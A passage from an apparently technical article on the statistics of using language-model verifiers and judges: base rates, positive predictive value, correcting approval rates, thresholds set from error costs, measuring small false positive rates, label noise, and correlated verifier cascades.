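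The base rate also depends on the generator (the model that writes the outputs) and on its task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, report that AI agents had failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96% at the three difficulty levels of a benchmark. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend items from several catalogues. Titles that were not in the catalogue made up between 0.6% and 2.7% of film recommendations and between 49% and 61% of toy recommendations. A detector of invented titles would have a very different PPV for films than for toys, even if the same model recommended both.

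### Recomputing PPV for a new base rate

With a TPR and an FPR in hand, the user only has to put the new π into the PPV formula. Some evaluations report a PPV and the make-up of the test set but neither rate. The odds form still works, because the likelihood ratio is the same on both sides and cancels:

odds after approval in use = odds after approval in the test × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in the test)

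Suppose the verifier in our running example had a PPV of 78.5% on a test set where 30% of outputs were right. The odds that an approved output was right were 3.65 to 1, and the base-rate odds were 30 to 70, or 0.429. Where 2% of outputs are right, the base-rate odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying 3.65 by 0.0204 / 0.429 gives new odds of 0.174 after approval, so the PPV is 0.174 / 1.174, the same 14.8% as before.

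Both methods assume that the threshold, the TPR and the FPR stay the same. Medical textbooks encourage this assumption. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", and mentions only in parentheses that study design and population can change them. When the verifier is a language model, those changes can be large.

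### Labelling a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to draw a random sample of the outputs the verifier will score and have people mark each one right or wrong. If 8 of 400 are right, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%. For the verifier in the running example, that interval gives a PPV between 8% and 26%. If 40 of 2,000 are right, the interval narrows to 1.5% to 2.7%, and the PPV is between 11% and 19%.

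The sample for estimating the base rate has to come from all outputs, including those the verifier rejects, because a sample of approved outputs estimates the PPV instead. If the verifier is already running and nobody plans to change the threshold, sampling approved outputs requires less labelling. Finding 15 right outputs among 100 approved ones puts the PPV between 9% and 23%, which is slightly more precise than the estimate from labelling 400 outputs at random. Predicting the PPV before deployment or at another threshold still requires the base rate.

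### Correcting the raw approval rate

The raw share of outputs that the verifier approves is not a reliable estimate of the base rate, although verdicts are easier to get than labels. The running verifier approves 11.5% of outputs when only 2% are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw share is too high when the base rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when it is above that point. The crossover is at 75% for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and at about 40% for the running verifier.

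Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in an epidemiology journal in 1978. The approval rate is a mixture of the two error-prone rates:

approval rate = TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the verifier approves 1,150 of 10,000 outputs. The estimated base rate is (0.115 − 0.10) / (0.852 − 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.752, or 2.0%.

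The correction recovers the true base rate here because the example uses the exact FPR. The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either can change the estimate a lot. Here are the estimates for the same 11.5% approval rate when the FPR measured on the test set is slightly off.

| FPR used in the correction | Estimated base rate | Implied PPV |
|---|---|---|
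| 9% | 3.3% | 24% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 11% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 12% | below zero | none |

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. Let a be the approval rate on n unlabelled outputs, and suppose people have labelled m₀ wrong outputs and m₁ right ones to measure the two rates. Then the variance of the estimate is roughly

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − π)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

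When π is small, the last term in the brackets is close to zero and the FPR term dominates. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling a small pilot set first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind of output contributes more uncertainty. At a base rate of 2%, that means labelling about 40 wrong outputs for every right one.

Even large samples don't make the estimate precise at that base rate. With 10,000 verdicts and 5,000 labelled outputs of each kind, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 3.4%. Labelling about 400 randomly chosen outputs gives the same standard error. The correction is worthwhile mainly when the 10,000 labels already exist, for instance in a benchmark's answer key, and the verifier's TPR and FPR on those labelled outputs also hold for the new ones.

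A rival method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the approval rate on all outputs and subtracts the verifier's average error on a labelled random sample of them. A tuned version starts from the share of right outputs in that sample and uses the verdicts only for a small adjustment, weighted to minimise the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the untuned version has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Its formulas give these standard errors for the running example, with 1,000 randomly chosen labelled outputs and unlimited verdicts on the rest.

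| Method | Standard error, in percentage points (true base rate 2%) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.27 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 0.96 |
| Labels alone, ignoring the verifier | 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.42 |

At a low base rate, the first two methods do worse than ignoring the verifier's verdicts and using only the labels. The tuned version does slightly better than the labels alone, improving the estimate about as much as another 120 labels would. Most of the verifier's approvals are false positives here, so the number of approvals is weak evidence of how many outputs are right.

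### Where the correction breaks down

Published attempts have run into this problem. Ravikumar applied the correction to a language model that checked whether each recommended title was in the catalogue. For the film catalogue, people had labelled only three titles as missing, and three of the four corrected rates of invented titles were negative. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

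Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. In a calibration set, the model matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, an FPR of 3.2%, so any set in which it matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs got a corrected estimate of zero. Such a zero means that the method can't distinguish the true rate from zero, and it depends on an FPR estimated from three errors.

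A better response is to apply the correction where positives are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy, which occur in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, an FPR of even 1% would produce ten false positives for each true one. The study therefore corrected only within the reports its search had picked out, where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher. This approach can't recover any cases the search missed.

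No correction is possible if the verifier never gives a positive verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language model as judge and an automatic gate meant to flag faulty conversations. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is minus the FPR, so the estimate is zero or negative however many defects there are.

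The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the developers had not connected the gate to the judge's scores. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The researchers found this in the code that ran the tests and in the judge's logged scores, and could not have learned it from the flag rate alone. The same paper calculates the true defect rate for a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches a fifth of the faulty ones. The rate would be 50% if the gate never flagged a sound conversation and 33% if it flagged 5% of them, but nobody had measured which was closer to the truth.

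A small denominator also magnifies errors in the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that any error in the numerator is multiplied by 1 / (TPR − FPR). For the verifier in the running example, this factor is only 1.3. When Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, which gives a factor of 2.6. For answers by Gemma 3 12B, the difference was just 0.09, with an interval that included zero, and the factor is about 11.

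Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen method stays unbiased when the base rate differs between the calibration set and the new outputs, while prediction-powered inference may not. This advantage requires the verdict to depend only on whether the output is right. In Fiedler's biology test, the verdict clearly also depended on which model generated the output. Reusing one model's calibration for another could even make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero.

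Calibrating each side separately avoids that bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a difference corrected this way had an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points.

### Easy and hard problems in one average

Even an exact base rate can be misleading if it averages over easy and hard problems. Suppose half of 10,000 outputs answer easy problems, where 60% are right, and half answer hard ones, where 1% are right. The overall base rate is 30.5%. At a TPR of 85.2% and an FPR of 10%, the verifier's approvals break down as follows.

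| | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 2,556 | 200 | 93% |
| Hard problems | 43 | 495 | 8% |
| All | 2,599 | 695 | 79% |

The 79% is correct for all approvals combined, but not for easy or hard problems separately. A user who trusts an approval on a hard problem because of the published 79% will be wrong about twelve times in thirteen. Hard problems account for only a sixth of the approvals but 71% of the wrong ones. People also most want a verifier for hard problems, since they can check easy answers themselves.

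### A high AUROC from difficulty alone

Mixing easy and hard problems also distorts AUROC. A scorer could ignore the answer and give every output on an easy problem a 1 and every output on a hard problem a 0. Of the 3,050 right outputs in the mix, 3,000 (98.4%) would get a 1, as would 2,000 of the 6,950 wrong ones (28.8%). With ties counting as half, the AUROC would be (0.984 + 1 − 0.288) / 2, or about 0.85. On any single problem, all the answers would tie, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the scorer couldn't help anyone choose between them.

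Bulut writes the general relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both outputs answer the same problem. If the test set has one output per problem, λ is zero, and the pooled figure contains no direct evidence about telling right from wrong on a given problem. Repeated attempts barely change this. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07% of pairs came from the same model working on the same task.

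They illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor of failure that uses only the two tasks' failure rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but 0.50 within each task. On a collection of 80,036 attempts, a score based only on how often the same model failed the same task had an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the agent's first five turns had a pooled AUROC of 0.69, but only 0.54 within tasks. They estimate that stopping bad attempts early would save resources only if the within-task AUROC were at least 0.84 to 0.93.

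The same pattern appears in attempts to predict from a language model's internal signals whether its answer will be right. Bulut reconstructed a published classifier that reads a model's activations after the first four tokens (word fragments) of its answer. Its AUROC was 0.849 when answers were pooled across problems, but 0.496 within problems, no better than chance. A measure of problem difficulty alone reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1.

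Signals that a model computes over a whole answer can do somewhat better. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested a confidence score based on the probabilities of the model's words. The score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time when they answered different questions and 58% of the time when they answered the same one. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for different questions, because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

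A user can still use difficulty to decide which problems to send to a stronger model or a person. But a developer who claims that a verifier checks answers should report its AUROC among answers to the same problem, or at least compare the verifier with a baseline given only the question.

### Whether TPR and FPR carry over

The mixed example assumed that the TPR and FPR are the same on easy and hard problems. Medical researchers call the failure of this assumption the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a continuous quantity above a fixed cut-off. When fewer people have the disease, those who do tend to be closer to the cut-off and harder to detect, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people tend to be further below it, so specificity rises. In the model, sensitivity and specificity vary by about 30%, and the likelihood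 ratio rises as the disease becomes rarer, by as much as tenfold.

*Variation in Verification* is the most thorough test of the equivalent question for language models. It used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, all with answers that a program or a reference key could check: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on general academic knowledge and 901 that require reasoning about text. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each served as both generator and verifier. A verifier received the problem and one proposed solution, wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect". Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across all 15 generators.

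When the researchers split the problems into four groups by difficulty, the TPR rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while the FPR showed no consistent trend. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected correct solutions that disagreed with their own wrong ones. In the hard group, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of false rejections.

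This lowers the PPV on hard problems by more than the base rate alone would. If the TPR in the mixed example fell to 50% on hard problems while the FPR stayed at 10%, the PPV there would drop from 8% to 5%. On multiple-choice questions, the PPV can fall to zero. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer and approves about half of the wrong ones, because the generator chose the same wrong option, so all its approvals are wrong. Zhou and colleagues offer this as the reason some verifiers did worse than guessing on the hardest reasoning questions.

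The strength of the generator mainly affected the FPR. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured it only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible slips. Strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the finished solution looked sound. TPR rose slightly with stronger generators, but it was already high for most pairs. (The FPR also depends on whether the two models are related, as Lu and colleagues found.)

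With an FPR of 83% on the strong generator's solutions, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.2, even if the verifier approves every correct solution. With an FPR of 32% on the weak generator's solutions, it can be up to 3.1. Suppose the weak generator is right 30% of the time and the strong one 70%. Verification could then raise the share of correct solutions from 30% to 57% for the weak generator, but only from 70% to 74% for the strong one. Upgrading the generator raises the base rate but can also raise the verifier's FPR. If it does, a PPV calculated with the old FPR will be too high.

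Zhou and colleagues saw this in practice when they used GPT-4o to verify answers to 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty. Keeping only the approved answers shrank the gap in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Accuracy rose most for weak to middling generators.

Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, and this relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR levelled off at about 0.65 as verifiers became more capable. On the hardest problems and with the strongest generators, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with GPT-4o made little difference.

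The models in this study are now old, and current verifiers probably have better rates throughout. The dependence on the generator may still hold, since it also appeared with two models trained to reason at length and with a 235-billion-parameter model. Unlike the others, the two reasoning models had better FPRs as well as better TPRs on easier problems.

For language models, TPR falls on hard problems, where right outputs are rare, just as sensitivity falls in the medical model when a disease is rare. But the FPR doesn't reliably fall to compensate, so the likelihood ratio gets worse where it would improve under the medical model. A user therefore needs the TPR and FPR for the generator in use, measured separately on easy and hard problems. Sorting the problems doesn't require an answer key, because Zhou and colleagues found the same trends when they estimated difficulty without labels.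 Most of the labelling can then go to the hard group, where a random sample will contain few right outputs and the PPV is most sensitive to errors in the base rate.

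## Choosing a threshold and measuring a small false positive rate

A user can rarely change how many outputs are right, but can usually move the verifier's threshold. Solving the PPV formula for the FPR gives the rate that the threshold has to achieve.

### Working backwards from the PPV

Solving the formula for the FPR gives the highest rate that a target PPV allows:

FPR ≤ TPR · π/(1 − π) · (1 − PPV)/PPV

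Suppose 2% of outputs are correct, the verifier approves half of the correct ones, and the user wants 90% of approvals to be correct. The FPR can then be at most 0.5 × 1/49 × 1/9, or about 0.11%. The table gives the limit for other cases, with the TPR still at 50%.

| Share of outputs that are right | Highest FPR for a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 90% | For a PPV of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.62% | 0.056% |
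| 2% | 1.0% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.006% | 0.0005% |

At a TPR of 50%, the example verifier has an FPR of 1%, about nine times too high for a PPV of 90%. Raising the threshold lowers the FPR, but it also lowers the TPR, so the FPR has to fall even further. The verifier reaches a PPV of 90% only at an FPR of 0.03% and a TPR of 14%, where it approves 27 right outputs and 3 wrong ones out of 10,000.

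Measured rates are often far higher than these limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, a language model approved 33.6% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which would give a PPV of 5% at a base rate of 2%. In another, a model trained to score answers approved only 2.0% of wrong ones but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which would give a PPV of 38% at the same base rate. A rule-based checker approved no wrong answers, but it compared each answer with a key, and users who already have a key have little need for a verifier.

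### What each mistake costs

A target of 90% is often just a round number. The costs of the two possible mistakes give a better-founded threshold. Let c be the cost of approving a wrong output and b the cost of rejecting a right one. If an output has a probability p of being right, approving it costs (1 − p)·c on average and rejecting it costs p·b. Approval is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ c / (b + c)

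If approving a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the user should approve any output that is more likely right than wrong. If approving a wrong output is nine times as harmful, the user should approve only outputs that are at least 90% likely to be right.

Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the same rule for a doctor who must either treat a patient or keep monitoring them. He argues that TPR and FPR are the wrong quantities for this decision because they give the probability of a test result given whether the patient is ill, whereas a doctor knows the result and has to infer the illness. He knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. That seems too strong for a user who also knows the base rate and the costs. The best threshold is the score that is (1 − π)/π × c/b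 times as common among right outputs as among wrong ones, and this factor is the slope of the ROC curve at that point. For the verifier in the running example and 10,000 outputs, the rule gives these thresholds.

| Cost of a wrong approval, relative to a missed right output | Required probability | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 134 | 287 | 32% |
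| Equal | 50% | 61 | 22 | 73% |
| Nine times | 90% | 15 | 1 | 95% |

None of these PPVs is better than the others without the costs. (Decision analysts weigh right and wrong approvals by the same costs in a measure called net benefit.)

### The least certain approval

The required probability applies to the least certain approval, an output that scores exactly at the threshold. The PPV is an average over all approvals and is usually higher. At an FPR of 10%, the running verifier has a PPV of 15%, but an output at the threshold has less than a 3% chance of being right. At that score, the curve for right outputs is 1.3 times as high as the curve for wrong ones, so its odds of being right are 1.3 to 49. That threshold makes sense only for someone who would rather approve 37 wrong outputs than miss a right one.

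The difference between the average approval and the least certain one matters most when the average looks acceptable. At an FPR of 1%, the PPV is 50.5%, so approvals roughly break even on average for a user who considers wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally bad. But an output scoring exactly at the threshold is right only 23% of the time. Raising the threshold until such an output is right half the time removes 39 right outputs and 76 wrong ones. About 73% of the remaining approvals are right, and the TPR is about 30%.

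### Calibrated scores

The cost rule needs a probability, and many verifiers' scores aren't probabilities. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of outputs with that score that are right, so 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. A user with calibrated scores can set the threshold at c/(b + c), and the PPV will be at least that high.

Calibration holds only for the population in which it was established. On a balanced test set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1. Where 2% of outputs are right, the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%, even if the verifier scores right and wrong outputs exactly as before.

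A new generator can shift the scores too. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested 19 scoring models on wrong mathematics answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 approved more of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still favored the stronger model's wrong answers, no more than chance would produce. This remedy works only for verifiers that give scores, because a pass/fail test suite has no threshold to reset.

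Calibrated scores also don't control the share of right outputs a verifier rejects or the share of wrong ones it approves. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example. A verifier gives 99% of outputs a score of 0.005 and the other 1% a score of 0.5, and both scores are calibrated. A user who wants to reject at most 1% of right outputs rejects everything that scores 0.01 or less. Here are the results for 100,000 outputs.

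| Score | Outputs | Right outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | Rejected |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | Approved |

The user loses 495 of the 995 right outputs, or about half. The score of 0.005 correctly gives the chance that a rejected output is right, but the user has read it as a limit on the chance that a right output gets rejected, which is the inverse fallacy again. The PPV, in contrast, is exactly the 50% that the accepted outputs' score implies.

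To control an error rate, a user has to set the threshold on labelled outputs of the relevant kind. E-valuator does this for AI agents, which a verifier scores after every step and can stop at any point. It learns how the scores of successful and failed runs differ on one set of labelled runs, then sets the threshold on separate successful runs. In a test on a question-answering task, each method was allowed to stop at most 40% of successful runs. A cut-off of 0.4 on the verifier's raw scores stopped 60% of them, and recalibrating the scores didn't bring the rate within the limit. E-valuator stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones. Its guarantee on the error rate covers only new runs that resemble the labelled ones.

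Calibration is hard to check. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, calculates that on a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions, differences in calibration error below about 0.028 are noise, while the limit for accuracy is 0.006. Wang also proves that no method can detect miscalibration in a sample too small to contain about one expected error. At the toy verifier's low score, one output in 200 is right, so detecting miscalibration there requires labelling at least 200 outputs.

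### How many wrong outputs a small FPR takes

If a verifier has an FPR of f, the chance that it approves none of n wrong outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. A clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, any f for which this chance is below 5%. The number of wrong outputs needed to show that the FPR is below f is therefore

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − f), or roughly 3/f

Sadhuka and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the fewest labelled runs their method needs to set a threshold. A limit of 5% requires 59 examples, so Gao's 69 harmless requests were barely enough.

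A verifier that approves none of 500 wrong outputs in a test could still have an FPR of 0.6%. If its TPR is 22% and 2% of outputs are right, its PPV would then be only 43%, so most of its approvals in use would be wrong despite the clean test. Bounding the FPR at 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong outputs with none approved, and many more if even a few are approved.

| Wrong outputs approved in the test | Highest plausible FPR with 500 wrong outputs | With 3,000 | Wrong outputs needed to bound the FPR at 0.1% |
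|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.26% | 7,800 |

Even a verifier with a true FPR of 0.03% has a 59% chance of approving at least one of 3,000 wrong outputs. A developer who wants to show that the FPR is below 0.1% should therefore plan to test more than the minimum of 3,000.

The threshold must be final before this test. A developer who sets it just above the highest-scoring wrong output in the test set will measure an FPR of zero for any verifier. Trying many versions has a similar effect. Suppose 20 versions of a judge's prompt all have a true FPR of 0.6%. Each has a 5% chance of approving none of 500 wrong outputs, so if their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a measured FPR of zero. Choosing the prompt and threshold on one set of labelled outputs and measuring the rates once on another avoids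 both problems.

Small sets also make the choice of threshold unreliable. *VeRA* (2026) describes a system that generates mathematics problems and screens them with a judge, which must tell the correct answer from altered ones in five trials. The researchers compared two thresholds on 50 problems that people had already judged. Requiring four correct trials let through one bad problem and rejected three good ones, while requiring all five let through no bad problems and rejected 14 good ones. The difference between one false acceptance and none could easily be luck, since the true rate could still be 6% even if all 50 problems had been bad and none had passed. The 11 extra rejections are better evidence of a difference between the thresholds. The researchers chose to require four correct trials and had experts audit the problems that passed.

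### When the labels are wrong

The smaller the FPR, the more a few wrong labels distort its measurement. Suppose 1% of the outputs that a test set labels wrong are in fact right. The verifier approves those at its TPR, so the measured FPR is 0.99·FPR + 0.01·TPR. At the running verifier's strictest threshold, with a true FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 22%, the measured FPR is 0.32%. At a base rate of 2%, the measured FPR gives a PPV of 59%, while the true PPV is 82%.

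Label errors can also hide false approvals. Suppose a verifier approves 15 of 3,000 wrong outputs, and all 15 also fool the person labelling the test set, who marks them as correct. The measured FPR is then zero, but the true FPR is 0.5%. The risk is greatest when a model similar to the verifier supplies the labels.

The proportion of correct outputs in the test set determines which rate labelling errors distort more. The next table assumes that the labeller marks 1% of correct outputs as wrong and 1% of wrong outputs as correct, and it again uses the strictest threshold.

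| Test set | Measured FPR (true value 0.1%) | Measured TPR (true value 22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the outputs right | 0.32% | 22% |
| 2% of outputs right | 0.10% | 15% |

In the second set, the outputs labelled right include 98 that are actually wrong and only 198 that are actually right, and the verifier rejects nearly all of the 98. Medical statisticians know this effect well. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found that recall and specificity depend on prevalence when the reference labels contain errors, and *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* found that as prevalence rises, the error in specificity grows and the error in recall shrinks. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares several ways to correct for this, but such methods generally require the labels' error rates.

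A 1% label error rate would be low for an AI benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in a large set of mathematical reasoning steps. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined programs that passed the short test suites of MBPP, a set of Python exercises with about three tests each, but failed a larger suite of about 105 other tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 such cases from one training experiment, using written rules and human rulings, and confirmed only 47.57% as wrong code. Counting every such case as a false approval could therefore make the measured FPR about twice the true one.

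For the same reason, a strong verifier can look worse than it is. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reread 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the benchmark labelled correct. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the human graders had missed. Another nine had minor flaws, and only two of the rejections were baseless. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. However, they reread only rejections that disagreed with the labels, and correcting those labels can only improve the verifier's score. A fair check would also reread a sample of approved proofs that were labelled correct.

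Wrong labels can even lead to choosing the wrong threshold. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested a system that reuses stored answers when a new question is close enough to an old one. Raising a similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 appeared to increase the system's best net lead from 1.42 to 5.18 percentage points, but the researchers later traced that gain to label noise. In a blinded check on one dataset, about 40% of the borderline answers labelled as wrong were reusable. Comparisons between methods at the same error rate changed by at most about 0.2 points, so the noisy labels distorted rankings less than absolute rates.

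### Labelling a sample of approvals

Alternatively, one can estimate the PPV directly by labeling a random sample of the outputs the verifier approves in use. This doesn't require knowing the base rate, TPR or FPR, or assuming that rates measured on other outputs still hold. If 82 of 100 sampled approvals are right, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV is 73% to 89%.

The same 100 labels are also enough to estimate a small FPR, with much less labeling than a set of 3,000 wrong outputs would need. At its strictest threshold, the running verifier approves 0.54% of all outputs. If 18% of those approvals are wrong, wrong approvals make up about 0.1% of all outputs. Nearly all outputs are wrong, so the FPR is also about 0.1%, with a range of 0.06% to 0.15% given the uncertainty in the audit. The verifier has to score about 18,000 outputs to produce 100 approvals, but people label only those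 100.

An audit of approvals can't measure the TPR, because the right outputs that the verifier missed are among the rejections. In the running example, 156 of the 9,946 rejections are right outputs, so labelling 100 random rejections would find only one or two. The audit also covers stricter thresholds, because their approvals are a subset of the current ones, but it doesn't cover looser thresholds.

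Outputs that answer the same problem tend to share errors, so any of these samples is less informative than its size suggests. Zhang's figure of 47.57% has a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The interval would have been about two points either way if the 2,821 approvals had been independent, but test suites repeatedly approve the same wrong programs on the same tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one problem. If false approvals were equally correlated, 3,000 wrong outputs at eight per problem would give only as much information as about 640 independent ones. Sampling more problems, with fewer outputs from each, gives more information for the same labelling budget.

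### Sending uncertain outputs to a person

A verifier can approve outputs that score above a high threshold, reject those below a low one and abstain on the rest, which then go to a person. If the verifier in the running example approves outputs above its 0.1% FPR threshold and rejects those below its 10% FPR threshold, it abstains on 1,096 of 10,000 outputs, or 11%, and a person has to check these. A reviewer who made no mistakes would find 126 right outputs among them. With the verifier's own approvals, that makes 170 right and 10 wrong outputs approved, a PPV of 95% with the TPR still at 85%.

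Costs also determine the two thresholds for checking outputs by hand. Suppose an output has probability p of being right, rejecting a right output costs b, approving a wrong one costs c, and a check by hand costs r. Checking is better than rejecting when p is above r/b, and better than approving unchecked when 1 − p is above r/c. If a check costs a twentieth as much as either mistake, a person should check every output with between a 5% and a 95% chance of being right.

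Abstaining can do harm when nobody takes over the rejected task. Iyengar studied a software repair agent whose patches were scored by a language model. The agent had one attempt per issue, and a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1% because the verifier rejected correct patches. The share of issues fixed counts a wrong patch as no worse than no patch, so c in the cost rule is zero. The best threshold is then also zero, which means submitting every patch.

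### A second check

A user can also require approval from two verifiers. If both perform like the one in the running example and their errors are independent, both approve 1% of wrong outputs (10% of 10%) and 73% of right ones. The likelihood ratios multiply, 8.52 × 8.52 = 72.6, and the PPV rises from 15% to about 60%. A single verifier with a threshold strict enough for an FPR of 1% would approve only 50% of right outputs. Running the second verifier only on outputs the first approves, as a two-stage citation checker does, also reduces the number of checks.

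If both verifiers make the same errors, the second adds nothing. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between the two verdicts on wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs that both approve is

FPR² + ρ · FPR · (1 − FPR)

The same formula with TPR gives the share of right outputs. The table uses the same correlation for both.

| Correlation | Combined FPR | Combined TPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
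| 0 | 1.0% | 73% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 74% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 76% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 85% | 15% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes about a third of the improvement. Han (2026) points out in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that two verdicts on each wrong output are enough to estimate the correlation. The wrong outputs must come from the generator in use, as they must when measuring the FPR.

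Language models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which would give the pair in the table a PPV of about 26%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, but adjusting for difficulty removed only a small part of the shortfall. Choosing more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated. Errors were also more correlated among models from the same developer.

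The benefit of repeated checks also depends on the task. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers by Llama-3.1-70B, then compared one randomly chosen verdict with the majority of nine randomly chosen verdicts. On mathematics problems, the majority vote raised the TPR from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised the FPR from 50.7% to 53.4%, so approvals became no more reliable. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the majority vote cut false approvals by a quarter and approved 7% more of the right answers.

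Adding more checks of the same kind has diminishing returns. Wrong outputs that pass the first check are more likely to pass similar ones, so each further check removes a smaller share of them. In one of Han's simulated examples, half the answers are right, each check approves all of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and the correlation between the checks' errors is 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the surviving answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the errors were independent. If some wrong outputs always pass, they also limit the PPV. With 2% of outputs right and 1% of the wrong ones undetectable, the PPV can't exceed 67%, however many checks are added. If the checks also reject right outputs, adding enough of them can eventually lower the PPV, because the right outputs may run out before the undetectable wrong ones do. Han tested this theory only on synthetic data, but Kohli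 and Iyengar's measurements are consistent with it.

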